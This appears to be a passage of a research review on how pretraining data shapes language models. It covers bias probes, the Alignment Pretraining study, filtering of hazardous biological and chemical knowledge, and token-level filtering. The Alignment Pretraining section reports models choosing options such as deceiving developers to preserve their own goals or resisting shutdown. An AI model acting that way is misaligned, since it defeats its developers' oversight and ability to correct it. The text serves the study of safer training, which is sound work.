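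The evidence for race and gender is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The main figure's caption reports no significant differences by gender or race, although the text describes racial ones. The differences also vary in direction. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had high scores for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, which is not the usual stereotype. Reading level is only one aspect of an answer, and a different test of behaviour might have found a gap.

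An internal association doesn't necessarily affect decisions, as Abdullah X found with Chilean surnames. Pushing a model's activations hard along a direction can change its decisions, but the natural differences between groups along that direction may be too small to do so. Fuentes and Mueller didn't test the base models, so it is also unclear whether later training had hidden these associations. Their method would be most useful to a developer as a second check after changing a corpus. If the assistant's answers became less biased but its activations did not, the improvement might not carry over to untested tasks.

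### Changing how a corpus portrays AI

Films, news articles and safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that learns from such text acts like those systems when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. To find out, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining text.

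They began with 550 billion tokens of web text and other material. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text, and replaced it with other documents. For two others, they kept the original text and added documents written by language models, about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations.

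The test consists of 4,174 questions with two options, one of which is harmful but useful to the AI, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other. The base models chose the harmful option this often:

| Pretraining text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
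| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI. A model that picked at random would choose the harmful option 50% of the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45% and 40% of the time, so it had only a weak preference for behaving well. The good examples seem to have taught the model a strong preference, which is harder to do by removing text.

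All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preferences between answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the harmful option in 34% of the situations that the documents covered, and the model with good examples did so in 9%. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25 but was still large.

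The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was better than the unfiltered one after post-training. Li and colleagues found the same reversal with toxic text. In both cases, a model with more bad examples in its pretraining was easier to correct later.

Developers may not have to train a model from scratch to get the benefit. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pretraining produced most of the improvement and lowered average ability by at most four percentage points.

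This method may achieve less in practice than these results suggest. The added documents included an average of about 2,800 for each question in the covered set, which is close to training the model on the test. The other set is a fairer measure, but the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The reported margins account for different prompt wordings but not for differences between training runs. Each run took about 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so repeating them would be expensive. The 550 billion training tokens are also few compared with the 15.2 trillion used to train the Swiss Apertus models.

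In principle, a developer could use the same approach to change how a model treats nationalities, for example by adding favourable text about Pakistan instead of searching for all the hostile text. In the AI questions, one option is right, and more examples of it are better. But a developer wants the model to treat countries even-handedly, and several million favourable documents about one of them could produce a new bias.

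### Removing a body of knowledge

Filtering has had its clearest success with hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with documents related to biological weapons removed. Their strongest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining corpus. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions presented without answer options, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer.

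The effect of filtering also lasted through later training. The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this text as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but restored none of the filtered knowledge. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it.

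The results of filtering depend on the filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to the chance baseline, without removing useful abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When a general article contained a few medical words, they kept the article but prevented the model from learning to predict those words. This did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology than deleting documents did.

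They expressed the effect as a slowdown in training:

slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token filtering and 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size, because larger unfiltered models keep learning more medicine, which widens the gap between them and a filtered model. This is encouraging for filtering at scale, but it may not apply to bias. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, rewriting text to reduce gender bias helped less when the corpus was larger.

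Filtering medical tokens also made it easier to train the models to refuse medical questions. Filtering toxic data tends to make this kind of training harder, so the two cases differ after post-training as well as before it.

Knowledge filters still have to be strict. *DETER* (November 2026), a paper on a way to suppress knowledge during pretraining, reports that a medical classifier set to the usual balance between misses and false alarms would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. It also reports that a model can learn a good deal from a few such documents, so the researchers removed far more than that setting would have, 20% of all the text.

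### Whether an attitude is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why filtering works better for hazardous knowledge than for toxicity. They suggest that knowledge of a laboratory technique is precise and comes from a small number of documents, while a model can learn rudeness almost anywhere and needs no precise knowledge to be rude. They base this on comparing their models with those from other projects, which used different filters, model sizes and tests.

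How widespread the text is could matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a corpus of 100 million documents, a laboratory technique appears in 100,000 and 5 million are hostile to group A. A filter that catches 95% of each kind leaves 5,000 documents about the technique and 250,000 hostile ones. It would have to catch 99.9% of the hostile documents to leave only 5,000.

But changing an attitude may not require such thorough removal. A few thousand clear explanations could be enough to teach a model the technique, while how it describes group A probably depends more on the balance of its training data. If 25 million documents mention A, the filter reduces the hostile share from 20% to about 1.2%, which might be lower than for most other groups. By this reasoning, an attitude should be easier to change than knowledge, provided that the filter can find 95% of the hostile text.

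That condition is the main difficulty. A filter can recognise an insult, but a newspaper's habit of mentioning A only in crime reports is hard to detect because each report may be accurate and politely written. Token filtering has the same limitation. It could hide an insulting adjective and keep the rest of the article, but there is no single word to hide when the bias lies in the choice of stories.

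The experiments suggest attitudes are fairly easy to shift but hard to eliminate. Strict filtering halved toxic output in the models that Longpre and colleagues trained. Removing discussion of AI shifted the models of Tice and colleagues by 14 to 18 points, while adding about 1% of new text shifted them by 34 to 36. Because attitudes shift fairly easily, a developer who balanced a corpus could lose the benefit if the later training data were slanted. Waight and colleagues used only 6,400 examples of scripted news to change how a 13-billion-parameter model described China. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's post-training data were more one-sided than its pretraining data.

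None of these large pretraining experiments rebalanced how a corpus treats political positions, nationalities or ethnic groups. The work on AI's portrayal comes closest, but changing text about AI may affect a model's behaviour more strongly than changing text about Pakistanis would, because the model is told that it is an AI.

Researchers could compare knowledge and attitudes directly by inventing an example of each, so that no other text could teach them. They could add a fictional technique and hostility to a fictional nationality to the same corpus, in equal numbers of documents, and vary how thinly they spread each one. They would then filter both equally well, train several models, and test them before and after identical post-training. At the size Tice and colleagues used, three runs with the filter and three without would take about 120,000 GPU hours for a single level of spread.
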